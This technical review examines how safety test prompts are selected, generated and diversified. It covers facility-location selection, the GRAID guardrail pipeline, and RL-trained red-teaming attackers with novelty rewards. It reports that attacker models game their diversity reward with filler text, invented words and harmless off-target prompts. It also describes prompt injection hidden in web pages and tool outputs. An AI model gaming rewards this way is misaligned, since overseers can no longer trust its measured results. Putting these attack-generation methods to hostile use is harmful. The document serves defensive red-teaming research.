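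Facility location used embeddings of each prompt together with its correct answer or other grading information. The table gives the average relative error for models outside the group used for tuning. Area error is the average of the errors calculated separately for each of the five areas, while in overall error an overestimate in one area can cancel an underestimate in another.

| Method | Area error, 80 prompts | Overall error, 80 prompts | Area error, 200 prompts | Overall error, 200 prompts |
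|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 14.1% | 5.0% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| DPP, centred embeddings | 26.6% | 7.7% | 15.9% | 7.5% |
| DPP, cosine | 40.5% | 12.9% | 39.5% | 11.8% |
| k-center | 29.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 10.6% |
| Random | 21.3% | 8.4% | 17.4% | 7.9% |

Facility location beat random selection and twelve other baselines at almost every size, though one DPP variant had a slightly lower overall error, 4.8%, at 200 prompts. The k-center method had a higher overall error than random selection at both sizes, which fits its tendency to select outliers. Choosing the prompts that models found hardest was far worse, with area errors of nearly 70%. A set of extreme cases is a poor basis for estimating how often a model fails, though it can be useful for finding weaknesses.

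The two DPP rows differ in whether the method first subtracts the average embedding (centring). At 200 prompts, the area error was 39.5% without centring and 15.9% with it. A shared offset in the embeddings could produce this gap. However, the centred version also kept the vectors' different lengths, so the comparison does not isolate the offset. Yao and colleagues attribute the weaker DPP results to a tendency to take most prompts from a single benchmark.

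The comparison between facility location and random selection has a weakness. Yao and colleagues set the similarity between prompts from different benchmarks to zero, which pushes facility location to spread its choices across benchmarks. They made no similar adjustment to random selection. The two largest benchmarks hold at least 39% of all the prompts, so a random set of 80 would take at least 31 from them on average and miss many of the small benchmarks. Random selection with a quota per benchmark would be a fairer comparison, but the results don't include it. Facility location still clearly beat random selection without the zeros, but prompts from different benchmarks also differ in format, so the embeddings alone may have spread the choices across benchmarks.

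The method also relies on model scores to choose one setting, although it is described as "evaluation-unsupervised". If all the similarities between prompts are kept, the first few prompts chosen cover almost everything a little, and later choices add hardly anything. Yao and colleagues therefore kept only the highest similarities for each prompt. They chose how many to keep by testing different values against the scores of twelve models, then measured the errors on the other six. A builder with no model scores would have to guess this number.

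Ling and colleagues reported less favourable results in November 2026. When they kept 20% of the prompts in one benchmark at a time, facility location and three other methods based only on prompt text often had much larger errors than random selection. In this setup, the methods could not benefit from spreading the selected prompts across benchmarks. Ling and colleagues also chose facility location's settings by geometric coverage alone and used a smaller, 384-dimension encoder.

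Random samples are hard to beat in this setting because their estimates are right on average. If a model passes half of 1,000 prompts, a random sample of 200 will typically miss the true pass rate by about 2.5 percentage points. Facility location isn't guaranteed to be right on average. If prompts near the centre of a cluster are easier than those at its edge, a set of central prompts will overstate the model's score every time. A plain average also gives a prompt that represents fifty others the same weight as one that represents two, and Ling and colleagues used plain averages for all the text-based methods.

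Even when facility location works, its advantage over random selection can shrink quickly as the selection grows. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) chose whole tasks from a leaderboard and used them to predict models' scores on the others. On one collection, facility location's lead was 0.157 with one task but only 0.023 with five, and the lead with five was not statistically significant. The scores varied in only a few main ways, so most random sets of five tasks captured them.

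Ling and colleagues' method, BestRand, uses models' behaviour instead of embeddings. It draws a random pool four times the desired size and runs five inexpensive models on it. It then draws 128 random subsets of the pool and keeps the one whose average scores are closest to the pool's. Across 44 text benchmarks at 20% of full size, the average error was 1.73 percentage points, compared with 2.11 for a single random sample. A safety team that needs a small set for routine testing could do the same with failure rates, provided that the five models fail on prompts similar to those the model under test fails on.

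### How GRAID places new prompts

Selection is limited to existing prompts. GRAID, the guardrail-data pipeline that Kazemi Rad and colleagues presented at the EMNLP conference in 2025, also generates new ones at chosen positions. Its geometric stage writes new prompts near existing ones, and its reflective stage rewrites prompts until they are far enough from their originals.

The seed prompts come from BeaverTails and WildGuard, a second public collection of labelled prompts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues merged the harm labels into four broad categories and took 600 examples per class. They clustered the prompts with all-mpnet-base-v2, divided them into 50 bins by length, and sampled evenly across the bins to avoid favouring any length. They accepted a prompt only if its "l2 similarity" to those already chosen was below 0.95. They don't explain how they turned a Euclidean (l2) distance into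 a similarity, but if the number works like cosine similarity, the filter removes only near-copies.

They cleaned WildGuard before measuring distances. Among other things, they removed code snippets and words longer than 35 characters, which often came from injected text or jailbreaks outside their categories. This keeps garbled outliers out of the distance filter, but it could also discard attacks that another guardrail would need to detect.

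In the geometric stage, each seed prompt x gets a target vector, the sum of its token embeddings:

t = e(x₁) + e(x₂) + … + e(xₙ)

These are the fixed vectors that the language model Llama 3.1 8B looks up for each token before it processes the text. The sum is the same in any word order, so two prompts that use the same tokens to ask for different things get the same target. Because the target is a sum instead of an average, the position GRAID aims for depends on the prompt's length as well as its content. If the token vectors were perpendicular and had length 1, the target's length would be 4.5 for a prompt with 20 different tokens and 10 for one with 100. If the vectors shared a common direction, the target would grow faster with the number of tokens.

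Kazemi Rad and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to receive this vector, followed by an instruction to write a malicious question on a named topic. The loss is

loss = cross-entropy + α · Σᵢ wᵢ ‖t − eᵢ‖

where eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th output token and α is 3. The cross-entropy term trains the model to predict the correct text. The other term penalises distance from the target, and the weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, give more influence to the output tokens closest to it.

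The penalty compares a sum of many token vectors with one token at a time. With the same perpendicular vectors and a 20-token original, an output token that appears in the original is √19 (4.36) from the target, and one that doesn't is √21 (4.58) away. For a 100-token original, the distances are 9.95 and 10.05. The difference shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of tokens in the original, so under these assumptions the penalty has less influence on long prompts. Kazemi Rad and colleagues also tried comparing the target with the average of the output tokens, but that encouraged very short texts. They chose α from six values between 0.5 and 10, none of them zero, so the results don't show whether the penalty helps.

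To produce new data, the pipeline gives the model an existing prompt's target vector and category, and asks it to reconstruct the prompt. The vector doesn't contain enough information for an exact copy, so the output differs somewhat from the original, which is the stage's only source of novelty. Kazemi Rad and colleagues describe target vectors spread across the embedding space, but every target belongs to a prompt the builder already has, so the method is not directed at gaps in that space.

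### Moving away from the original

The reflective stage works in the opposite direction. Another language model, Mixtral, writes four variants of each prompt. A variant fails if its cosine similarity to the original exceeds 0.85, this time measured with all-mpnet-base-v2. Mixtral also checks whether the variant still fits the original's category and makes at least one of the permitted changes. When a variant fails, Mixtral tries again, for up to five rounds.

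The permitted changes include synonyms, a different tone, grammatical mistakes, irrelevant information and possibly meaningless strings of characters. Several of these can move an embedding without changing the request, and adding text is one of the easiest. The accepted variants were much longer than their originals. On BeaverTails, their average sentence length rose by 79%, compared with 29% for the rejected variants. On WildGuard, the increases were 59% and 37%. Variants could be rejected for reasons other than similarity, so the distance rule may not explain the whole difference, but a builder who balances the seeds by length should check the balance again after this stage.

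The distance rule compares a variant only with its own original, so two nearly identical variants of the same prompt can both pass. Variants of different prompts can also pass when they are close together in embedding space. Mixtral is instructed to produce substantially different variants, but no distance check enforces this. A final check across the whole set would catch these near-duplicates.

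### What the GRAID results can be credited to

Kazemi Rad and colleagues trained two classifiers on each version of the data and tested them on separate prompts from the same collections. F1 combines precision (the share of prompts flagged as a class that belong to it) with recall (the share of prompts in the class that get flagged), and the overall figure is the average F1 across classes. These results are for ModernBERT, one of the two classifiers.

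| Training data | Examples per class | BeaverTails F1 | BeaverTails accuracy | WildGuard F1 | WildGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds only | 600 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Seeds and geometric stage | 1,200 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Both stages | 2,400 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Both stages, variants unchecked | 2,400 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

After the geometric stage, performance improved greatly on BeaverTails, but on WildGuard F1 rose and accuracy fell. RoBERTa, the other classifier, showed the same pattern on WildGuard, where its F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.73 and its accuracy fell from 0.78 to 0.77. Kazemi Rad and colleagues nevertheless say both stages improved every metric.

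ModernBERT's loss of accuracy probably comes from harmless prompts. Its overall F1 on the WildGuard seeds is 0.68, higher than the 0.63 average for the four harm categories, so the overall figure must include at least one other class, presumably harmless prompts. If there is exactly one, F1 for that class fell from about 0.87 to 0.74 after the geometric stage, while the average for the harm categories rose from 0.63 to 0.73. The classifier seems to have become better at recognising harm but worse at recognising harmless prompts, so users could see more false alarms.

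The gains can't be credited to geometry, because the geometric stage also doubled the amount of training data. No control added 600 examples per class without the target vectors and the distance penalty. The extra prompts may have helped simply because they came from a model fine-tuned on each collection and so matched the style of the test prompts. The significance tests resample the test prompts, so they can't separate the effect of position from the effect of more data.

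The last row of the table is a size-matched control for the reflective stage. It uses Mixtral's variants, including those that failed the checks. On BeaverTails this gave an F1 of 0.63, compared with 0.68 for the checked variants and 0.67 with no variants, so more data does not always help. The checks seem useful, at least there, but the distance rule is only one of three. Dropping the 0.85 limit while keeping Mixtral's two judgements would show what the distance rule contributes.

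Kazemi Rad and colleagues warn that the geometric approach depends on the quality of the embeddings, and that in very high-dimensional spaces "distances and similarities may become less meaningful". Llama's token vectors have 4,096 dimensions. The most direct test of the geometric stage would be to fine-tune the same model on the same seeds without the target vector or the penalty, generate 600 prompts per class with it, and retrain the classifiers. Adding 600 more real prompts per class instead would show whether the generated ones are worth the effort.

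## Rewarding an automated attacker for distance

GRAID steers a language model towards positions its builders picked, while other methods let a model find distant prompts by trial and error. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers it, and a classifier scores how harmful the answer is. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring prompts more likely. If the score also includes embedding distance, the attacker learns to write prompts that the encoder places far from earlier ones, whether or not a tester would call them new.

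### Why success alone leads to repetition

Suppose an attacker writes prompt i with probability pᵢ, and that prompt succeeds with probability rᵢ. A reward for success alone trains the attacker to maximise

expected reward = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

If one prompt succeeds 90% of the time and a hundred others succeed 89% of the time, the attacker's best policy is to write the first one every time. If they all succeed equally often, variety doesn't affect the reward, so training tends to reinforce whichever successes come up first. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) identifies both problems. Training usually also penalizes the attacker for drifting from its original language model, which preserves some variety. But when Hong and colleagues raised that penalty, the attacks became more varied and less successful.

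Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the loss of variety. In each of three runs, a Qwen2.5 attacker with 14 billion parameters trained against Phi-4-mini, a small defender that learned in turn to refuse the attacks that had worked. The attacker's reward was for success only. At each checkpoint it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests, and Tava embedded them with BGE-large and calculated

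diversity retained = mean distance between attacks on the same request, after training / the same mean before training

Because each distance compares two attacks on one request, the harm stays fixed and the ratio reflects framing, wording and length.

After 24 attacker updates, the ratio was between 0.61 and 0.63, and the share of requests on which the first attack beat the original defender had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell, once reaching 1.66 times its starting value.

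Part of the drop comes from length. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and even before training, longer attacks were closer together. When Tava compared only pairs of similar length, the ratio was 0.68 to 0.72. That correction is incomplete because in two runs nearly all the late attacks fell into the longest length band, which has no upper limit.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how varied the attacker's strategies are. By the last update, 79% of the successful attacks in one run used a hypothetical framing, such as fiction or a thought experiment. In another run, four strategies each accounted for 17–32%. Yet the two runs had almost the same ratio, 0.64 and 0.62. The comparison is rough because the strategy shares pool attacks on many requests, and the same encoder, rather than people, assigned the strategy labels. Tava also decided when to stop after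 seeing interim results. No run had a novelty reward, so the experiment shows the problem but does not test a remedy.

### Curiosity-driven red-teaming

The remedy that Hong and colleagues proposed is to pay the attacker for being unlike its own past. Their reward adds three terms to success: a bonus for randomness, a penalty for sharing word sequences with earlier prompts, and a penalty for similar embeddings,

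novelty reward = − average of cos(x, x′), over all past prompts x′

They print a sum, but also say the term stays between 0 and 1, which fits an average. Training a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 attacker with this term produced more varied prompts than training on success alone, with a similar or higher success rate. A rival method rewarded variety in the target's responses instead, and its attacker kept writing nearly the same prompt and collecting different answers.

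A penalty that averages cosine similarity over everything the attacker has written gradually stops penalising repetition. If a prompt has an average cosine of m with t past prompts, writing it a second time raises its penalty by only (1 − m)/(t + 1). Suppose an unusual prompt has a cosine of 0.10 with every past prompt, and a different, unused prompt has a cosine of 0.15 with each of them. The table shows the penalty for both prompts.

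| Penalty | Unusual prompt, 1st time | 2nd time | 17th time | Unused prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the history, starting from 9 prompts | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Average over the history, starting from 999 prompts | 0.100 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.15 |
| Average over the 16 nearest, starting from 999 prompts | 0.10 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.15 |

When the attacker has written few prompts, the unused prompt gets a higher reward immediately. With 999 past prompts, the attacker can write the unusual prompt 59 times before the unused one gets a higher reward. The runs by Hong and colleagues produced 40,000 to 100,000 prompts, so by the end one more copy of a prompt hardly changed the reward.

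The same fault can be seen geometrically. For embeddings of length 1, the average cosine with the history equals the dot product with the history's mean embedding, so the reward reduces the history to one vector. The attacker scores higher by moving away from that vector, and it can keep scoring well for a long time by staying near a single distant spot.

### DiveR-CT

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, made this criticism and replaced the full history with the 16 nearest past prompts (last row of the table). They also changed how success counts, so that the attacker has to keep its average harmfulness score above a threshold, such as 0.7, but gains nothing from scoring higher. The weight on success rises when the average is below the threshold and drops when it is above, which frees the attacker to pursue variety.

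The comparison used the 2024 setup with GPT-2 models and matched the methods by success rate. The Vendi Scores appear on a reduced scale, presumably divided by the sample size of 1,000.

| Method | Attack success | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi Score (scaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0.885 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Curiosity | 0.868 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| DiveR-CT | 0.869 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
| Curiosity, less weight on success | 0.692 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
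| DiveR-CT, lower threshold | 0.686 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| DiveR-CT, lower threshold, full history | 0.692 | 0.411 | 0.117 |

Either novelty reward is far better than none. In the last row, where the reward uses the full history again, DiveR-CT still had a Vendi Score of 0.117, against 0.084 for the curiosity method at the same success rate. The nearest-neighbour version scored 0.123, but its lead over 0.117 is smaller than the standard errors over three runs. So most of the gain on this score seems to come from relaxing the demand for success rather than from using nearest neighbours. The full-history version also had the highest mean pairwise distance, which is close to what it was trained to maximise.

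The same encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, supplied both the reward and the two diversity scores, so the table mainly shows that training worked. Zhao and colleagues also report several results that don't depend on that encoder. At matched success rates, for example, DiveR-CT's prompts shared fewer word sequences with one another than the curiosity method's did, although both rewards encouraged that directly. In a more practical test, the team fine-tuned the target to refuse each method's successful prompts, then tested the resulting models on three public sets of attacks. Those trained on DiveR-CT's prompts resisted best. This is better evidence of useful variety, although the prompts may have differed in other ways too.

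### What changes when distance becomes the goal

An encoder's quirks have a limited effect on a reported average distance, but they matter more when prompts are selected for distance. Suppose a prompt's score is the sum of a difference the tester cares about and an encoder effect the tester doesn't, and that the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. Over a whole set, the encoder effects average out. But among prompts that score two points above average, the encoder effect contributes an average of one of those points.

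A trained attacker can increase the effect beyond what selection produces, because it can write new prompts. Added length, new framing and odd wording can all move an embedding, and they are often easier to produce than a new harm. If the encoder were like the imaginary one in the crossed test, which places a new framing of a story further away than a new harm, an attacker rewarded for distance would learn to change the framing.

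The attacker can also earn the novelty reward regardless of how the target responds. Hong and colleagues warn that builders have to tune the weight on novelty to keep it from dominating training. When Zhao and colleagues used the curiosity method, at its default weights, against the better-defended chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, its success rate fell sharply while its prompts stayed varied. One would expect this if novelty had become the easier part of the reward to earn.

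### Signs that attackers collect the reward cheaply

Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI give the most direct report in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. They found that their attacker could easily increase diversity by adding arbitrary text, so they penalized length in every method they trained. They give no figures for the attacker without the penalty, so we don't know how much of the reward it could earn this way.

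They also observed that the curiosity method's attacks looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high diversity scores. They based this on reading examples, without a count or independent raters. The method's diversity score was also high only compared with training on success alone (0.08 against 0.02). Beutel and colleagues' own methods scored 0.11 to 0.15.

Six of the ten curiosity prompts that Zhao and colleagues print from their main experiment contain invented words or words run together, sometimes in long hyphenated chains. Such words make it easy to avoid repeating earlier word sequences, so the word-overlap penalty may explain them as well as the embedding term does. Three of DiveR-CT's ten examples also contain strange compounds, even though both methods included a classifier meant to discourage gibberish. The attacker had less opportunity to use filler here, since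 it could write at most 50 tokens, and its prompts got shorter during training.

Drift into harmless subjects may be the more serious problem. Hong and colleagues report 196 prompts that drew toxic responses from the chat version of Llama 2. The four in their main text are innocuous questions, such as what a child can do for a parent. The answers are confused and occasionally rude, yet the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities of 51% to 94%. One of DiveR-CT's successes against Llama 3 was a request for a joke about someone who wants forty cups of French fries, which the classifier scored at 94%.

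The novelty reward didn't cause those classifier errors. The attacker trained only on success also earned scores of 64–83% from Llama 3 for plain refusals. But it wrote nearly the same request each time, so a reader would spot the mistake quickly. A novelty reward encourages an attacker to find many different errors of this kind, which together look like a broad set of successful attacks.

These reports make it credible that an attacker can collect the distance reward easily, but none of them measures how often this happens. To measure it, a builder could train the same attacker with and without the distance term, then ask people to label the harm and framing of each prompt without knowing which version wrote it. Scoring the prompts with an encoder that wasn't used in the reward would be a useful check that takes less work.

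### Giving the attacker a goal

Beutel and colleagues get much of their variety from named goals. A language model first writes a long list of specific goals, or extracts them from an existing dataset, along with a yes-or-no question that tests whether a response meets each one. The attacker then trains on one goal at a time, with the reward

reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from its past attempts × length term

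Because the terms are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for failing at one by excelling at another. Unlike a novelty reward, the similarity term rewards closeness between embeddings. It keeps each first attempt close to an example for its goal, and because the examples are far apart, the attacks stay apart too. The difference term applies from the second attempt onwards and depends on the most similar past attempt at the same goal.

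One version of the difference term is meant to isolate style. It removes the directions that the goal examples span in embedding space before comparing attacks. Suppose two attacks on one goal have the embeddings (0.9, 0.436, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.436), where the first coordinate represents the goal. Their cosine is 0.81, but without that coordinate it is 0, so the attacker gets full credit for a new style. Real embeddings won't separate this neatly, because each goal example also has a style, and removing the directions the examples span removes some of that style too.

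These are the results for attempts to draw unsafe responses from GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over ten attempts per goal.

| Method | Diversity | Diversity of style | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Curiosity | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Goals, one attempt in training | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Goals, several attempts | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.86 |
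| Goals, several attempts, style version | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Attack success here means that a general moderation classifier flagged the response. When Beutel and colleagues instead measured whether the response met the attacker's assigned goal, the single-attempt attacker succeeded 15% of the time and the attackers trained on several attempts only 3%. Diversity rose as success at the assigned goal fell, so a builder who looked only at diversity would have missed this. The difference reward may not have caused the drop, since the term that ties attacks to the example covers only the first attempt.

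The goals worked better in a second task, where the attacker hid irrelevant instructions in web pages or tool outputs and each goal's yes-or-no question was the only measure of success. The trained attackers succeeded 32–42% of the time, and their diversity was 0.20–0.21, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23.

### Filling a grid of named categories

Rainbow Teaming, which Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't use distance. It keeps a grid with kinds of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. A language model rewrites existing prompts, and a new prompt replaces the one in its cell only if it works better. Adding filler to an old attack doesn't help, because the longer version lands in the same cell. But the method doesn't reward a risk or style missing from the grid, so it can't reveal a category its builders didn't think of.

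Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use such a grid to train attackers. They argue that differences between embeddings need not produce differences in risk or style. Their grid has 14 risks and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. During training, the attacker receives an instruction to fill one cell, and its reward is the average over responses of

reward = P(right risk) × P(right style) × P(response is unsafe)

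If a judge model gives these probabilities as 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. Four attackers divide the styles among themselves, and each periodically takes over the styles it produces most often.

Wang and colleagues compared this method, QDRT, with several others on three target models. The table shows the share of cells that each method filled. GFlowNets trains an attacker to write prompts in proportion to their reward, instead of concentrating on the highest-reward ones. It uses edit distance and embedding distance to keep near-copies out of its stored examples.

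| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Reward for success only | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNets | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Instruction naming the cell, no reinforcement learning | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| QDRT | 96% | 98% | 98% |

Much of QDRT's large lead probably comes from telling the attacker which cell to fill, since an attacker trained only to follow such instructions (fourth row) matched or beat GFlowNets. A filled cell also doesn't guarantee a successful attack, so Wang and colleagues add up the harmfulness scores of the best prompts in all the cells. On Llama, the total is 102.2 for QDRT and 80.2 for GFlowNets. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives about 0.7 for both, so QDRT found attacks for more cells, but its attacks weren't stronger on average.

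The comparison also favours QDRT because the same judge models supplied its reward and the final scores. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by having a different model relabel the styles. QDRT still led, by 96.2 to 71.7 on Llama and by similar margins on the other two targets. But the risk labels, the harmfulness scores and the list of styles stayed the same, so this check would not reveal an error in any of those.

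None of the methods in the table rewards an attacker for embedding distance, and the comparison leaves out the curiosity method and DiveR-CT, so it doesn't show how many of the named categories a distance reward would have filled. It does show that rewarding named categories fills more of them, which is useful if those are the categories a tester needs.

A builder can also keep distance out of the reward and use it only to discard repeats. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trains an attacker on pairs of prompts, one that made the target fail and one that didn't. Before each round of training, prompts that are nearly the same in meaning are removed, and then a language model removes invalid ones. The paper reports that success rose with each round without reducing diversity. Distances are more reliable for recognising near-copies than for ranking unusual prompts, and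 once a prompt has passed this filter, the attacker gains nothing by making it more distant from the others.

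## Does distance predict a new harm or a new failure?

Most of the results so far compare one set of embeddings with another. To find out whether distant prompts reveal new harms or failures, we need a measurement that doesn't come from an encoder, such as how a model responds or which harm a person thinks the prompt is meant to elicit. Distance has predicted failures with some success, at least in models that have just learned to refuse similar prompts. The evidence that it finds new harms is weaker, and one comparison of red-teaming methods is evidence against it.

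### Refusals fade with distance from the training prompts

Wang and colleagues, in *The Evaluation Game*, tested how far safety training spreads beyond the prompts used in it. They fine-tuned three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 8 billion parameters) to refuse 47 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of disguised harmful requests. They cycled through the 47 prompts until each model had trained on 1,600 examples. Then they gave each model 2,999 other prompts from the collection and sampled ten replies to each prompt. A larger model, OLMo 3.1, judged whether each reply was a refusal.

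Their distance is the nearest-neighbour novelty score, measured against the 47 training prompts. They computed it from vectors taken from the model's internal states before fine-tuning, and rescaled it so that the closest test prompt scores 0 and the farthest scores 1. They then fitted several curves to the refusal rates. The last two columns of the table come from a curve that is flat near the training prompts, slopes in the middle and is flat again far away.

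| Model | Average refusals before training | Average after | After, near the 47 | After, far from the 47 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 30% | 81% | 100% | 22% |
| Mistral | 12% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 | 29% | 74% | 87% | 26% |

Refusals rose sharply on prompts the models had never seen, but much less on the distant ones. For Llama and Qwen, the refusal rate on distant prompts after training was slightly below the average rate before training, so the training may not have helped there at all. The models still refused at most one of 30 harmless prompts, so they hadn't learned to refuse everything.

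In the theory accompanying this experiment, a fix covers every prompt within a fixed radius of a training prompt and no others. The actual boundary was more gradual, with Llama's refusals declining over more than 40% of the range of distances.

If developers have trained a model on a test set, rerunning that set or close variants of it will overstate how well the training fixed the model's failures. To find the failures that remain, testers would do better to use prompts far from the training data.

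But a test-set builder usually measures distance from the other test prompts. The model may never have trained on those, and it may have trained on something very close to a prompt that looks new to the builder. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the prompt farthest from the others in a test set is the most likely to cause a failure. To use the result directly, a builder would need to know what the model trained on, which outside testers rarely do.

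### What else changes with distance

The result depends heavily on the choice of vector. The table uses a vector that captures the main direction of a prompt's token states, averaged over all layers. Wang and colleagues also tried the plain average of the last layer's token states, which is closer to what many sentence encoders produce. They compared each curve with a flat line using WAIC, a measure of predictive accuracy with a penalty for flexibility. With the first vector, the best curve scored better than the flat line by 5,507 points for Llama, 3,667 for Mistral and 5,391 for Qwen. With the plain average, the margins were 877, 6.7 and 110, respectively.

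Even these figures overstate the evidence, because the curves treat ten replies to one prompt as ten independent observations. If a model nearly always refuses a prompt or nearly always complies, ten replies provide little more information than one, and the margins could shrink by a factor of up to about ten. The large margins would still be convincing after that, but Mistral's 6.7 would not. With plain averages, Mistral's and Qwen's overall refusal rates were almost the same as their rates near the training prompts, so these fits imply that only a few percent of the test prompts were far enough away to be refused less often.

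The experiment also makes it hard to separate distance from how typical a prompt is. The 47 training prompts came from the densest parts of the same embedding spaces, so prompts near them are typical of the collection and prompts far from them are unusual. A model might refuse unusual prompts less often regardless of its training. Wang and colleagues plot the refusal rates before training, but their curves describe the rates after training rather than the gain from training. A stronger test would fine-tune a second copy of each model on 47 prompts from elsewhere in the collection and check whether refusal rates are then highest near those prompts.

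Using a single judge adds another risk. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested 13 open models on every combination of five safety benchmarks' prompts and scoring methods. Unsafe rates had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when only the scoring method changed and 0.099 when only the prompts changed. They call the difference suggestive because they tested so few models. In one case, a benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses to its prompts as unsafe, while another benchmark's scorer marked about 12% of the same responses as unsafe.

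A judge that is equally strict on all prompts can't create a slope, but one that misreads a particular style could if that style is more common among distant prompts. Wang and colleagues chose a strong judge because weaker ones tended to miss refusals delivered in character or as a lecture, but they didn't repeat the analysis with a second judge.

They also did not label the harm or framing of the test prompts. A prompt can be far from the 47 because it requests a different harm, is framed differently or is longer, and their rewriting experiment suggests that changing only a prompt's form can move it in the embedding space. This may not matter to a tester who only wants to find failures. But if the model refuses less often because the framing is new, a builder who reports the distant prompts as new harms is wrong about what the model failed at.

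### Are clusters of prompts clusters of harms?

In *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to map which harms five safety benchmarks cover. They embedded the prompts with a MiniLM encoder, used UMAP to reduce each embedding to two numbers, and divided the resulting map into six clusters. GPT-4 gave the clusters labels such as self-harm, privacy and criminal planning. Prompts from the GretelAI benchmark were concentrated in the privacy cluster, and those from WildGuardMix in the self-harm cluster.

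To measure how well the clusters separate, they used the silhouette score. For each prompt it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other prompts in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. The average over all prompts was 0.472. A prompt has that score if it is about half as far from its own cluster as from the next one (a = 0.53b).

The silhouette score isn't independent evidence that embeddings separate harms, because both the score and the clusters come from the embeddings. UMAP is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, which can make groups look more distinct than they were before. Bennion and colleagues tried two encoders, two ways of reducing the embeddings' dimensions and two kinds of distance, and favoured the combinations with the highest silhouette scores. A high score shows that the final map contains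 separate groups, but those groups could differ in harm, style or source.

The cluster names don't settle the question either. GPT-4 was given only four prompts from each cluster, 24 in total, although the planned sample was 8,175. Its labels came from an existing list of harms, and none was "Other". Four neighbouring prompts will usually have something in common, so almost any cluster would get a plausible name. The team repeated the request, which shows that GPT-4 is consistent but not that the other prompts in the cluster fit the label.

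Length is an obvious alternative explanation. The median prompt in GretelAI and WildGuardMix has over 700 characters, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three benchmarks, and Bennion and colleagues name length as a possible confound. A fairer test could use the same data, because BeaverTails and AILuminate already have harm categories (14 and 12). It would cluster one benchmark at a time, to keep style and length more uniform, and count how often two prompts in the same cluster have the same label. The earlier clustering of cyberattack requests compared its clusters with existing categories, but none of those requests were hidden inside stories.

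Kadadekar used human labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe but don't name the harm. Kadadekar also showed that a prompt's embedding alone can help predict an unsafe response, because some topics lead to more of them. That doesn't make distance a useful guide, because the prediction relied on labelled examples to identify the risky regions, and a prompt far from all the others may be on a topic that rarely leads to unsafe responses.

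*Active Attacks* (2025), a paper on training automated attackers, provides the most direct evidence against using distance to measure how many kinds of harm a test set covers. One attacker trained with a novelty reward and another trained with GFlowNets both wrote prompts with relatively high average cosine distances, but the prompts were concentrated in a few harm categories.

To measure that concentration, the paper represents a prompt by its category alone, as a list of zeros with a single 1. Two prompts then have a cosine distance of 0 if they share a category and 1 if they don't, so for a large set the average is

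category diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

where pᵢ is the share of prompts in category i. This is the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. If 90% of the prompts are in one category and 10% in another, it is 0.18, whatever their embeddings look like. An even spread over ten categories would score 0.90. *Active Attacks* proposes a competing method and so has a reason to look for this weakness, but both measurements describe the same prompts, and they disagree.

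### Do prompts with similar meanings get similar responses?

Duplicate filters treat prompts with similar meanings as redundant, but whether two prompts are redundant as tests depends on how models respond to them. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* measures this as ranking redundancy, the correlation between models' scores on two test items.

The café prompts show how ranking redundancy can differ from similarity in meaning. Suppose six models receive A, the direct request for a fake five-star review, and models 1 to 4 refuse. If the same four refuse D, the fake one-star review of a rival, the ranking redundancy of A and D is 1, even though D involves a new harm. If models 2, 4 and 5 refuse C, the short story with the old harm, the ranking redundancy of A and C is 0. In this example, changing the framing reveals more about how the models differ than changing the harm does.

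In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (October 2026) used this approach to audit HELM Safety, a Stanford suite that combines five datasets into one safety score. They asked whether the four datasets that seem to test refusal of harmful requests measure a single trait. Three of the four no longer separate the models, which on average pass 92–94% of the items in those datasets. The fourth is HarmBench, where the audit covered 398 requests and 81 models.

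Stewart and colleagues used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate the ability of a student from the difficulty of a question. The chance that model i passes item j is

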